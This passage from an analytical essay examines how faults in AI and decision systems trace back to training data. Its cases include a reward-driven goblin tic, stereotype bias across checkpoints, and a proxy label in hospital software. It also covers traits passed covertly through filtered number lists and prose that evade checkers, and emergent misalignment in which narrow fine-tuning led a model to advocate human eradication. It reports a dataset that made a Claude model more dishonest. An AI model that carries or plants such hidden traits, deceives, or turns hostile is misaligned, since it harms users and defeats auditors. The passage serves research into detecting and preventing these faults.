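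This is the best evidence in the case. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks invite both goblins and high scores. But the goblin answers may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such test. Whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness may not matter much for the spread of the habit, because reinforcement learning makes whatever accompanies a high score more common, even if it didn't cause the score.

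The 76.2% figure is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. A small difference might have been enough, since in the experiments of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed from a judge to a model through a part of the reward that made up only a few per cent of its variance.

### How the goblins spread

A third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, and a reward that applied only to that personality could not directly explain them. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The same proportional rise can still mean very different amounts. For example, a rise from 1% to 10% with the prompt and a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% without it would both be tenfold.

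OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. The parallel rise fits that conclusion, but another reward in the same training run could have raised both figures. Retraining without the Nerdy reward would have tested this. The figures from actual use look less parallel. In the chart of personalities, references rose by 737.3% under Quirky and 452.9% under Cynical, but hardly changed or fell slightly under Professional and Efficient. The personality prompts may suppress the habit to different degrees, so the chart is compatible with transfer, but it suggests the transfer was uneven.

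Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled experiment on two small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always mentioned goblins, using one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) throughout each run, and then tested them under other system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one of the models mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt.

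By that result, OpenAI's goblin habit should have stayed with the Nerdy personality. But Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training can make later habits spread more widely. They first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it to flatter users under another prompt. Without the goblin stage, flattery was 20.7 points more common under its own prompt than elsewhere. With the goblin stage, the difference was only 7.4 points. The training method may matter as well. In a reinforcement learning experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tests under a programmer's prompt also cheated about half the time under a prompt that forbade it. A company therefore cannot assume that a habit it rewards in one setting will stay there.

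### The feedback loop and the repair

The next model, GPT-5.5, never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI explains the tic as a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The tic then becomes more frequent in the model's answers, and developers reuse those answers as fine-tuning examples, which makes the next model more likely to produce it. The search found the creature words in the later data, as this explanation requires. However, OpenAI gives no figure for their actual or expected frequency, and it does not trace the examples back to Nerdy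 answers. GPT-5.5 had also started training before anyone found the cause, so its mentions of goblins could have come from the reward, the reused examples or both.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The drop confirms how many of the mentions the Nerdy prompt was causing, but it cannot confirm where the model had learned the habit, because the model had not changed. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was too far along for these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt.

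Because OpenAI made both training changes together and reports no controlled retraining, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Finding out would take four versions of the model, as with the two skews in the bank's records. If the loop works as OpenAI describes, either change alone might achieve little, because a model trained on filtered data would relearn the tic from the reward, and a model trained without the reward would still copy it from the old answers. OpenAI also gives no goblin rate for a model trained with both changes. I am inclined to accept the reward as one cause of the habit, since the timing, the personality and the audit all support this, but how much the reused data added is still a guess.

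When the training data is public, outsiders can test what caused a fault by changing the data and retraining. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers assemble post-training data from separate sets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A chunk can also teach something by accident. If the coding examples happen to use formal language, the model may learn to answer formal questions with code. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Anthropic has not released that model's data, so Murray and colleagues traced similar faults in Tülu 3, whose data is public. Their tool searches for a feature of the prompt that triggers the wrong behaviour and for fine-tuning examples that pair the two. They then altered the data and retrained to check the causes, which was not done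 in the goblin case. The faults they traced to fine-tuning examples persisted after reinforcement learning.

### Stereotypes across 780 checkpoints

The goblins entered late, through a reward. Social stereotypes seem to enter much earlier. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Their main test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as one saying that old people can't learn new tricks and one saying the same of young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. The results for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, were:

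| Point in training | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% |
| Step 130,000 (6.8% of pretraining) | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% |
| After preference training | 59.9% |
| Finished model | 59.7% |

Yahia and colleagues found that the rise occurred in the first 130,000 steps, with about two thirds of it in the first 10,000. The model was learning to predict ordinary text over the same period. From step 2,000 onwards, it also tended to prefer the stereotype more in pairs whose words occurred together more often in its pretraining data. They suggest that the model picks up stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. The timing supports this explanation, but they did not test it by changing the training text.

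A score's distance from 50% is a poor measure of how stereotyped a model is, and the change in the score during training is more informative. Before training, when its parameters were random, the model already scored 56.9% on gender and 20.7% on religion, presumably because of the lengths and spellings of the sentences. After training, it scored 65.6% and 44.1%. A religion score below 50% would normally count as leaning against the stereotype, but the model's score had risen by more than 23 points during training.

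The study also compared ten versions of a smaller model that differed only in their random seed. Their overall scores were similar, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19.44 points, but that category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the range amounts to a difference of 14 pairs.

Changing the pretraining data had no simple effect on bias scores. Among 25 models trained on different mixtures, leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race score in opposite directions. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked in the top tenth raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Mixing two collections in different proportions gave StereoSet scores between 60.97% and 63.49%, with no consistent trend.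 Some of these differences are hardly larger than those between seeds, and each mixture had only one seed, so the results are not a sound basis for choosing a mixture.

Yahia and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that effective repairs have to happen during pretraining. The post-training they studied left the overall score almost unchanged, but nobody had designed it to lower that score. The test also measures the probability of ready-made sentences, and a chatbot could learn to avoid stereotypes in its answers without those probabilities changing much. They also tried a question-answering test, but the smaller models favoured particular answer letters so strongly that the results were unreliable. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters.

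Other preferences first appear in post-training. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one, cut off just before the result. A neutral predictor should rate heads and tails as equally likely. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct did so after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, but after preference training it rated whichever side led to the harmless task as more likely. A sister model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same sequence of stages and never developed this preference. The preference data for Instruct ranked chat answers, while the data for Think ranked the quality of reasoning. The two models also differ in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that the content of the preference data mattered, in which case knowing the stage alone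 would not have been enough to identify the source.

### Describing what preference data rewards

Movva and colleagues developed a method for finding out what a preference dataset teaches without deciding in advance what to look for. They convert both answers in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and puts a name to it, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices with

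P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the strength of the feature in answer A relative to B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A positive β means that people tended to choose answers with the feature, among answers of similar length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in how often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
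| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 points |

Developers often mix preference datasets, and one who mixes LMArena votes with HH-RLHF may therefore be rewarding and punishing refusals at the same time. Movva and colleagues then changed the labels on harmful LMArena examples, which improved safety by 37% on a standard test without hurting overall performance. This shows that the anti-refusal votes were a cause of the unsafe preferences in the retrained model.

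They add that a feature may only happen to accompany what the annotators liked, but a model can still learn it, as probably happened with the goblins. The method would probably have missed the goblins, because it uses only 32 features for a whole dataset, and a word that appears in a tiny share of answers is unlikely to get its own feature.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compressed preference data into a short list of written principles. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to the reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. It describes what the reward model favours, then rewrites the rejected answers in the preference data to correct the model. This is closer to what OpenAI needed, since the goblin preference was in a reward.

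### Predicting the effect of fine-tuning data

Reading fine-tuning data is not a reliable way to predict its effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a set of business examples used to train the model had made it more dishonest. In the paper's own test on 64 datasets, many of them built to have unexpected effects, machine-learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time and a leading language model did so 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

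Some newer methods measure the model's internal response to the data instead. A persona vector, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. As *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) explains, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and subtract the average activations:

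v = average with the trait − average without it.

Adding v to the activations makes the model show more of the trait. To screen a dataset, an analyst can run its examples through the model before training and measure how far their activations lie in the direction of v. A person can then check the examples that score high for, say, flattery.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, skip the named trait. They average the untrained model's activations over the whole dataset, add a multiple of that average while the model answers test questions, and treat the answers as a forecast of what training would do. They tried it on datasets that shift a model's favourites without any visible sign of doing so:

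| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast took about a fifth of the computing time of training. It was close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but an analyst who doesn't yet know the outcome couldn't choose the multiple that way. Every example in these datasets carried the hidden preference, whereas in practice a few such examples might be mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones. The method may be useful as a quick warning, but a reassuring forecast is weak evidence that the model won't pick up a hidden preference.

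None of these forecasts can cover answers that a model has yet to write, so a developer also has to monitor the model while it trains. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes one way to do this during fine-tuning. The method fixes the directions for seven traits, including honesty and harmlessness, at the start, then runs 115 neutral prompts through every checkpoint and records how far the average activation has moved along each direction. Because the developer has to choose the traits beforehand, the method would probably miss a fault that nobody expected, such as OpenAI's goblin problem.

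## Causes that measuring the data does not reveal

Measuring a dataset works best when the cause of a fault is a missing group or an uneven label rate. In one of the best-known cases of racial discrimination by software, checking for these would not have revealed the problem, because the software was trained on accurate records of something other than what it was meant to predict.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

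American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic selections from 17.7% to 46.5%.

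The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the following year, and it was about equally accurate for both groups. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the notation of the study, with R for the risk score,

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

was roughly true when Y was cost and false when Y was illness. At the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A model that predicts costs perfectly will then give the same score to a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not change this.

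The usual measurements would have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the hospital's sample, and their average costs were 12% higher than those of White patients ($8,442 against $7,540). Comparing labels by group would therefore suggest that the label slightly favoured Black patients. But they had 58% more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20), so their costs should have been higher still. An investigator could see this only by comparing the label with a separate measure of need. The software's inputs included diagnosis codes, so someone who already suspected the label could probably have made that comparison with the training data.

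To test the explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the hospital's data and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

| Label used in training | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
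| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other columns changed much less. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test counted chronic conditions, which are probably close to what the new label measured, so the figure may overstate the improvement. Comparing blood pressure or blood sugar would be a more independent check, since the original scores also understated Black patients' needs on those measures. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that the label was the main cause.

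Doctors reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile before enrolling them, and their decisions slightly reduced the racial gap rather than creating it. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

Proxy labels can also mislead in other fields. d'Alessandro and colleagues describe a police force that wants to predict violent crime but has few examples of it, so its analysts add petty offences to the label. The petty offences outnumber the violent ones and dominate what the model learns. If the records link petty offences to one ethnic group, the model will discriminate against that group even if violent crime is unrelated to ethnicity. An employer who uses length of service as a label for a good employee runs a similar risk, because women may leave sooner if the workplace is less pleasant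 for them.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Some harmful data contains nothing that a reader would question. In 2025 Alex Cloud and others reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A researcher instructs a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asks it to continue short lists of numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers. A second model, the student, starts as a copy of the original model and trains on the remaining lists without receiving the owl instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

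Cloud's team had other language models inspect the lists, but none could identify the hidden trait. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest that the link between an animal and certain numbers is an accident of the model's parameters, so the lists contain no meaning to find. A careful reader could have noticed a link based on meaning, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested their explanation by adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened a link based on meaning, but the trait passed on 1.9 times as strongly in one model and 1.3 times as strongly in another. They acknowledge that this does not prove that accidental links are the only cause.

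Their account fits the finding in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same base model. A different model would have different accidental links, so it would learn little about owls from the same numbers. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models. A list of numbers can therefore be harmful to one model and almost harmless to another, and an auditor cannot tell which from the list alone. Hadley and Gultepe had some success using the model itself. When they created the teacher's preference by adding a direction to its activations, the original model's average gradient on the number lists correlated with that direction. They do not report the same success for teachers given a written instruction, which is the standard setup.

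The training method also affects whether a trait transfers. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats. Students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all their parameters, and 87% of the time when it changed only a very small add-on to the model (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had attributed the effect to LoRA after finding similar results, partly because the effect peaked at medium-sized add-ons. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each add-on, the peak disappeared and smaller add-ons passed on the trait more strongly. Training all the parameters could also transfer the trait, but it needed far more lists.

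These percentages come from the step size that produced the strongest preference in each case, so a developer who was not looking for the effect might get a weaker one. The comparison still shows that the same data can have a large effect or almost none. "The lists made the model like cats" would explain the second student well but would be false for the first.

### Finding a hidden topic in ordinary text

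Measurement has a better chance when the teacher writes ordinary prose, but it can still fail. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions, and filters remove every answer that refers to the United Kingdom. The preference can still pass to models trained on the remaining answers, even models from other companies. The researchers who introduced the method tried many ways of checking the answers, and none reliably found the preference, even when the checker knew what to look for.

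Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, measured the whole dataset instead of single answers. They converted each answer a to question q into an embedding φ(a), subtracted the average embedding of other models' ordinary answers to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset D:

Φ(D) = average over D of [φ(a) − average φ(reference answers to q)].

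They then looked for the words closest to Φ(D). For one dataset with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, these included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum".

| Reference answers | Hidden topic found | False alarms | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the teacher without its preference | 97% | 7% | 0.83 |
| From other models | 57% | 11% | 0.46 |

Jürß and Liò could not detect the trace of the topic in a single answer, but they could when they averaged thousands, which is a success for measuring distributions. However, every answer in their datasets came from a teacher with the preference, and in practice such answers might be a small part of a mixed dataset. The closest words also tend to indicate a broad category, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and they do not show whether the text favours or opposes the topic.

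### Narrow training with broad effects

Data with one kind of flaw can also cause a different kind of harm. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even advocated human eradication. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A security check of the training data would have found the flaws in the code, but counting topics or hostile phrases would have given no reason to expect hostility to humans. Later experiments produced the same effect with bad advice and with examples that seem harmless individually, such as unusual aesthetic preferences.

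Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. The bad answers were therefore a cause, although they ran each combination with only one seed. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers could misbehave in different ways. Earlier research they cite found that insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice led to directly harmful recommendations. An investigator who measures only the overall rate could therefore match a fault to the wrong dataset.

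The fine-tuning data is not the whole cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that exist before the narrow training. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how it would score on them afterwards. The directions presumably came from earlier training, so measuring the insecure code alone would not fully explain the fault. A complete explanation based on the data would also have to cover whatever in the pretraining text taught the model to represent a hostile character.

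Superficial features of the data can also mislead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice until it became misaligned, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and further training on risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Someone who compared only the content of the two datasets would have thought the model was cured because the advice was safe.

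Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a hostile character already in the model, others think the model picks up the intent implied by the data, and others think the cause lies in the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and datasets, so nobody can yet test them against one another. Even a small proportion of harmful data can affect a model. Hadley and Gultepe note that a few examples can distort what a model learns, and research from October 2025 found that a roughly fixed number of harmful documents can matter whatever the dataset's size.

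### Data or algorithm

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to blame unfair results on the data or on the algorithm. d'Alessandro and colleagues summarise the case against the data as "discrimination-in, discrimination-out". They reason that, with unlimited examples and computing power, the best classifier would exactly reproduce the process that generated its data, so any discrimination in its output would come from that process. Obermeyer and colleagues also favour changing the data. They argue that choosing better labels can fix faults like the one they found, without new techniques for fitting the model.

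Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that choices in model design can cause or worsen unfairness. Her examples include training length and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Both can reduce accuracy for under-represented groups. Models usually take longer to learn rare patterns, so a model may miss them if training stops early. Differential privacy usually caps each example's effect on the parameters and adds random noise. The model will still learn a pattern shared by a million records, but may miss one that appears in only 50.

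Hooker also doubts that developers can rely on repairing the data. As *Bias in the Machine?* explains her argument, they would have to know in advance which attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. Both conditions are rare in practice. This is a good argument against depending on data repairs alone, but the data could still be a cause of the harm even if it is hard to repair.

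Compression is a cleaner test because it changes a finished model without changing its training data. Pruning deletes some of the model's parameters, and quantization stores them with less precision. If a gap grows when a model is compressed, compression is a cause. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls the effect on fairness an open question. In 2020 Hooker and others found that both methods could amplify unfairness in image models, while a 2023 study found that heavy pruning could do so but moderate pruning need not. For language models, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantization increased stereotyping and unfairness but reduced toxic output. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) describes a similar conflict for pruning, which can reduce some harmful output while worsening the treatment of minority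 groups. Developers therefore can't assume that compression will change a gap in a particular direction.

Even where compression does harm a small group, it may do so only because the group is small. Suppose a developer tries all four combinations and measures the error gap:

| | Full model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of equal size | 1 point | 2 points |
| One group is 5% of the data | 3 points | 9 points |

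Undoing the compression alone would remove 6 of the 9 points in the gap, and balancing the data alone would remove 7. A critic of the algorithm and a critic of the data could therefore each correctly say that their own repair would remove most of the gap. The two reductions add up to more than 9 points because each factor increases the other's effect.

Part of the dispute is about terminology. d'Alessandro and colleagues classify a proxy label as an error in specifying the problem, separate from their "data issues", while Obermeyer and colleagues describe changing the label as changing the data. Both groups agree on how to fix the problem. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) separates where unfairness arises from who is responsible for it, and concludes that it can arise at several stages, including data collection and the design of the algorithm. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) likewise says that the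 theories blaming prejudiced programmers and skewed data are probably both partly true.

### Fair labels and an unfair model

A mathematical result seems to support the critics of the algorithm. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, prove that a model that makes no errors has exactly the same outcome gap as its training labels. If the model makes errors, they state, its gap and the gap in the data are independent. They give an example with four people and a model that can use only a performance score:

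| Person | Performance score | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | High | Favourable | Favourable |
| Woman 2 | Low | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| Man 1 | Low | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Man 2 | Low | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |

Half of the women and half of the men have a favourable label, so the gap in the data is zero. The model gives a favourable prediction to half of the women but to neither of the two men, a gap of 50 percentage points.

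The example is correct, but "independent" is too strong. Within a group, the rate of favourable predictions can differ from the rate of favourable labels by no more than the group's error rate. It follows that

| gap in predictions − gap in labels | ≤ error(A) + error(B).

If a model is wrong about 3% of men and 5% of women, its outcome gap can differ from the gap in its data by at most 8 points. In the four-person example, the model is wrong about half of the men and none of the women, so the limit is 50 points, and the model reaches it. Balanced labels are therefore fairly reassuring when a model is accurate for every group. A low overall error rate is not enough, because the rate in a small group can still be high.

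The data in the example does have a fault. The performance score identifies the woman with the favourable label but not the man, so measuring how well the score predicts the label in each group would have revealed the problem. The example shows that label rates should not be the only test. An overall gap of zero can also hide opposite gaps, as in another of Liu and colleagues' examples, where women are 22 points ahead in one sector of employment and 24 points behind in the other.

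Prejudice in the data can produce a model that favours the people the prejudice was against. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) calls this "bias reversal". Suppose loan officers interview applicants and approve men who make a fair or a good impression, but only women who make a good one, and nobody records the impressions. If 90% of applicants who make a good impression repay, and 70% of those who make a fair one, then 90% of approved women will repay, compared with 80% of approved men if equal numbers of them made each impression. A model trained to predict repayment from these loans will rate women as better risks than men with the same recorded income, and the stricter the officers were with women, the higher it will rate them.

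An auditor who noticed how few women the bank had approved would probably expect the opposite. This reversal happens only if the officers are prejudiced, use information that the model lacks, and decide whose repayment the bank observes. If the developer used the officers' decisions as the label instead, the model would simply learn their prejudice, so the direction of the unfairness depends on which of the officers' records the developer uses.

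### Instructions at run time

A chatbot's output depends on the instructions it receives as well as its training. Nief and colleagues measured this with the number lists. They trained a model on lists from a wolf-loving teacher under a system prompt that told it that it was ChatGPT, and then asked for its favourite animal under three prompts:

| System prompt during the test | Answers that mention wolves |
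|---|---|
| The same ChatGPT prompt | 97.9% |
| No text | 13.0% |
| A prompt telling the model that it was Qwen | 0.9% |

The training data and parameters were the same in all three rows. An investigator who tested the model only under the Qwen prompt would have found no fault, and one who tested it only under the ChatGPT prompt might have blamed the fault entirely on the training data. Yet changing one line of instructions almost removed the fault.

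Changing the prompt takes much less work than retraining, so it makes sense to try it before searching the training data. But a fault that disappears under another prompt may still have a cause in the data. The original model mentioned wolves in only 8.9% of its answers, so the high figure needed both the number lists and the matching prompt. Similarly, the Nerdy prompt brought out much of the goblin habit at OpenAI, but a reward during training had probably strengthened it. To show that the instructions alone caused a fault, an investigator would have to give the same prompt to a model without the suspect training and get the same result.

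### Causes behind the data

When the data is responsible for a problem, someone or something still made it that way. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) separate three kinds of sources of such problems, using a scheme by Paola Lopez, a mathematician who studies technology and society. Their example is an algorithm the Austrian public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. It sorted people into high, medium and low chances, and only those in the middle group received support. Being a woman, having care duties and holding a non-European citizenship each lowered a person's score.

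Some faults in such a system are technical, such as using records from before the COVID-19 pandemic to predict employment after it. Others arise because inequality has distorted the records. For example, the service recorded only two genders, although Austrian law recognises more. Lopez calls this socio-technical bias. She uses the term societal bias for data that accurately describes an unjust situation, such as the lower chances of women and older people in the labour market. Newer records could fix the technical fault, and better categories or a legal claim could address the distorted records, but no correction to the dataset would improve women's chances of finding work. The service could, however, have used the same predictions to give women more support instead of less.

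Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the line between socio-technical and societal bias is not always clear, and the hospital case shows why. The bias was societal if the cost records were meant to measure spending, which they did accurately, but socio-technical if they were meant to measure illness, which they got systematically wrong. The classification therefore depends on what the developer meant the label to measure, which is not recorded in the label column.

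Measurements of the distribution also cannot separate people's behaviour from the attention they receive. d'Alessandro and colleagues give the example of a manager who watches some employees more closely because of a prejudice. The recorded rate of lateness is

recorded rate = true rate × share of days checked.

Suppose the files show lateness on 4% of days for group A and 8% for group B. Both groups may be late on 10% of days, with the manager checking group A on 40% of days and group B on 80%. Or group A may be late on 10% of days and group B on 20%, with the manager checking everyone on 40% of days. Both situations would produce identical files, so telling them apart requires other information, such as the manager's schedule of checks.

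A model can keep such a difference going. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one gets 60% of the patrols and therefore 60% of the recorded offences. If the police use software that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded offences, the split will stay at 60 to 40 indefinitely. Each year's data will seem to confirm the split, even though it may have been arbitrary at the start.

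Obermeyer and colleagues also could not tell from spending records why hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from care if they lack transport or cannot leave a job or a child. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. The best evidence the researchers cite is a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care, which suggests that the relationship between doctor and patient accounts for part of the difference.

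## Access to training data, group labels and the law

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the hospital software's unfairness to its training label because they had each patient's score, costs, diagnoses and recorded race, and could train new models on the hospital's data. Few investigators have all of this access. A full investigation requires the training data, records of how engineers prepared it, a group label for each person, and the code and computing power to retrain the model.

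| | Training data | Preparation records | Group labels | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | If staff kept them | Often missing | Yes, at a cost |
| EU regulator (high-risk systems) | On request | On request | Only if the developer has them | No explicit power |
| Outside researcher | Open models only | Sometimes | Usually guessed | Mostly small models |
| Person affected | Own record | No | Own | No |

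The developer has the most access to the training data and also the most to lose from an unwelcome answer. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, warns that when only developers use explanations, they supply the evidence, judge it and decide what to do about it. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could check the audit of the rewards in its account of the goblins.

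Even developers often lack group labels. American credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages. An analyst may therefore have to guess them from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

People affected by a decision can ask for their own data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. One driver's record isn't enough to measure how data are distributed across drivers. Drivers can pool their records, but those who join may differ from those who don't. Turki also reports a trade union institute's warning that proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken workers' data rights.

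### When the data is closed

Developers of the leading commercial models keep most of their training data secret. Outsiders can still show that a fault exists, for instance by repeatedly submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name, but tracing the fault to the data is much harder.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can measure a public dataset and assume that the two are similar. The assumption may be reasonable for web text, but a good match between the public dataset's counts and the model's outputs does not confirm it. For example, counts from LAION-400M predicted the pictures made by Stable Diffusion, which had not trained on it, about as well as they predicted those made by models that had. Researchers can also look for rarely used tokens in a model's parameters, but this requires a downloadable model and finds only one kind of gap in the training data.

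A third approach, membership inference, tests whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unexpectedly well. In 2024 Michael Duan and others tried several such tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and most did barely better than guessing. Even a perfect test would show only that a text was present, which doesn't help estimate a group's share of the data.

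Inferring the skew in training data from a model's outputs is the least reliable method. In the example from Seshadri and colleagues, someone who had only Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers would have greatly underestimated the share of women in its training images. A chatbot's output could also be the result of later training or hidden instructions. So a claim about a closed model's training data is usually a hypothesis, even when an outsider has documented the fault well.

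### What the EU requires for high-risk systems

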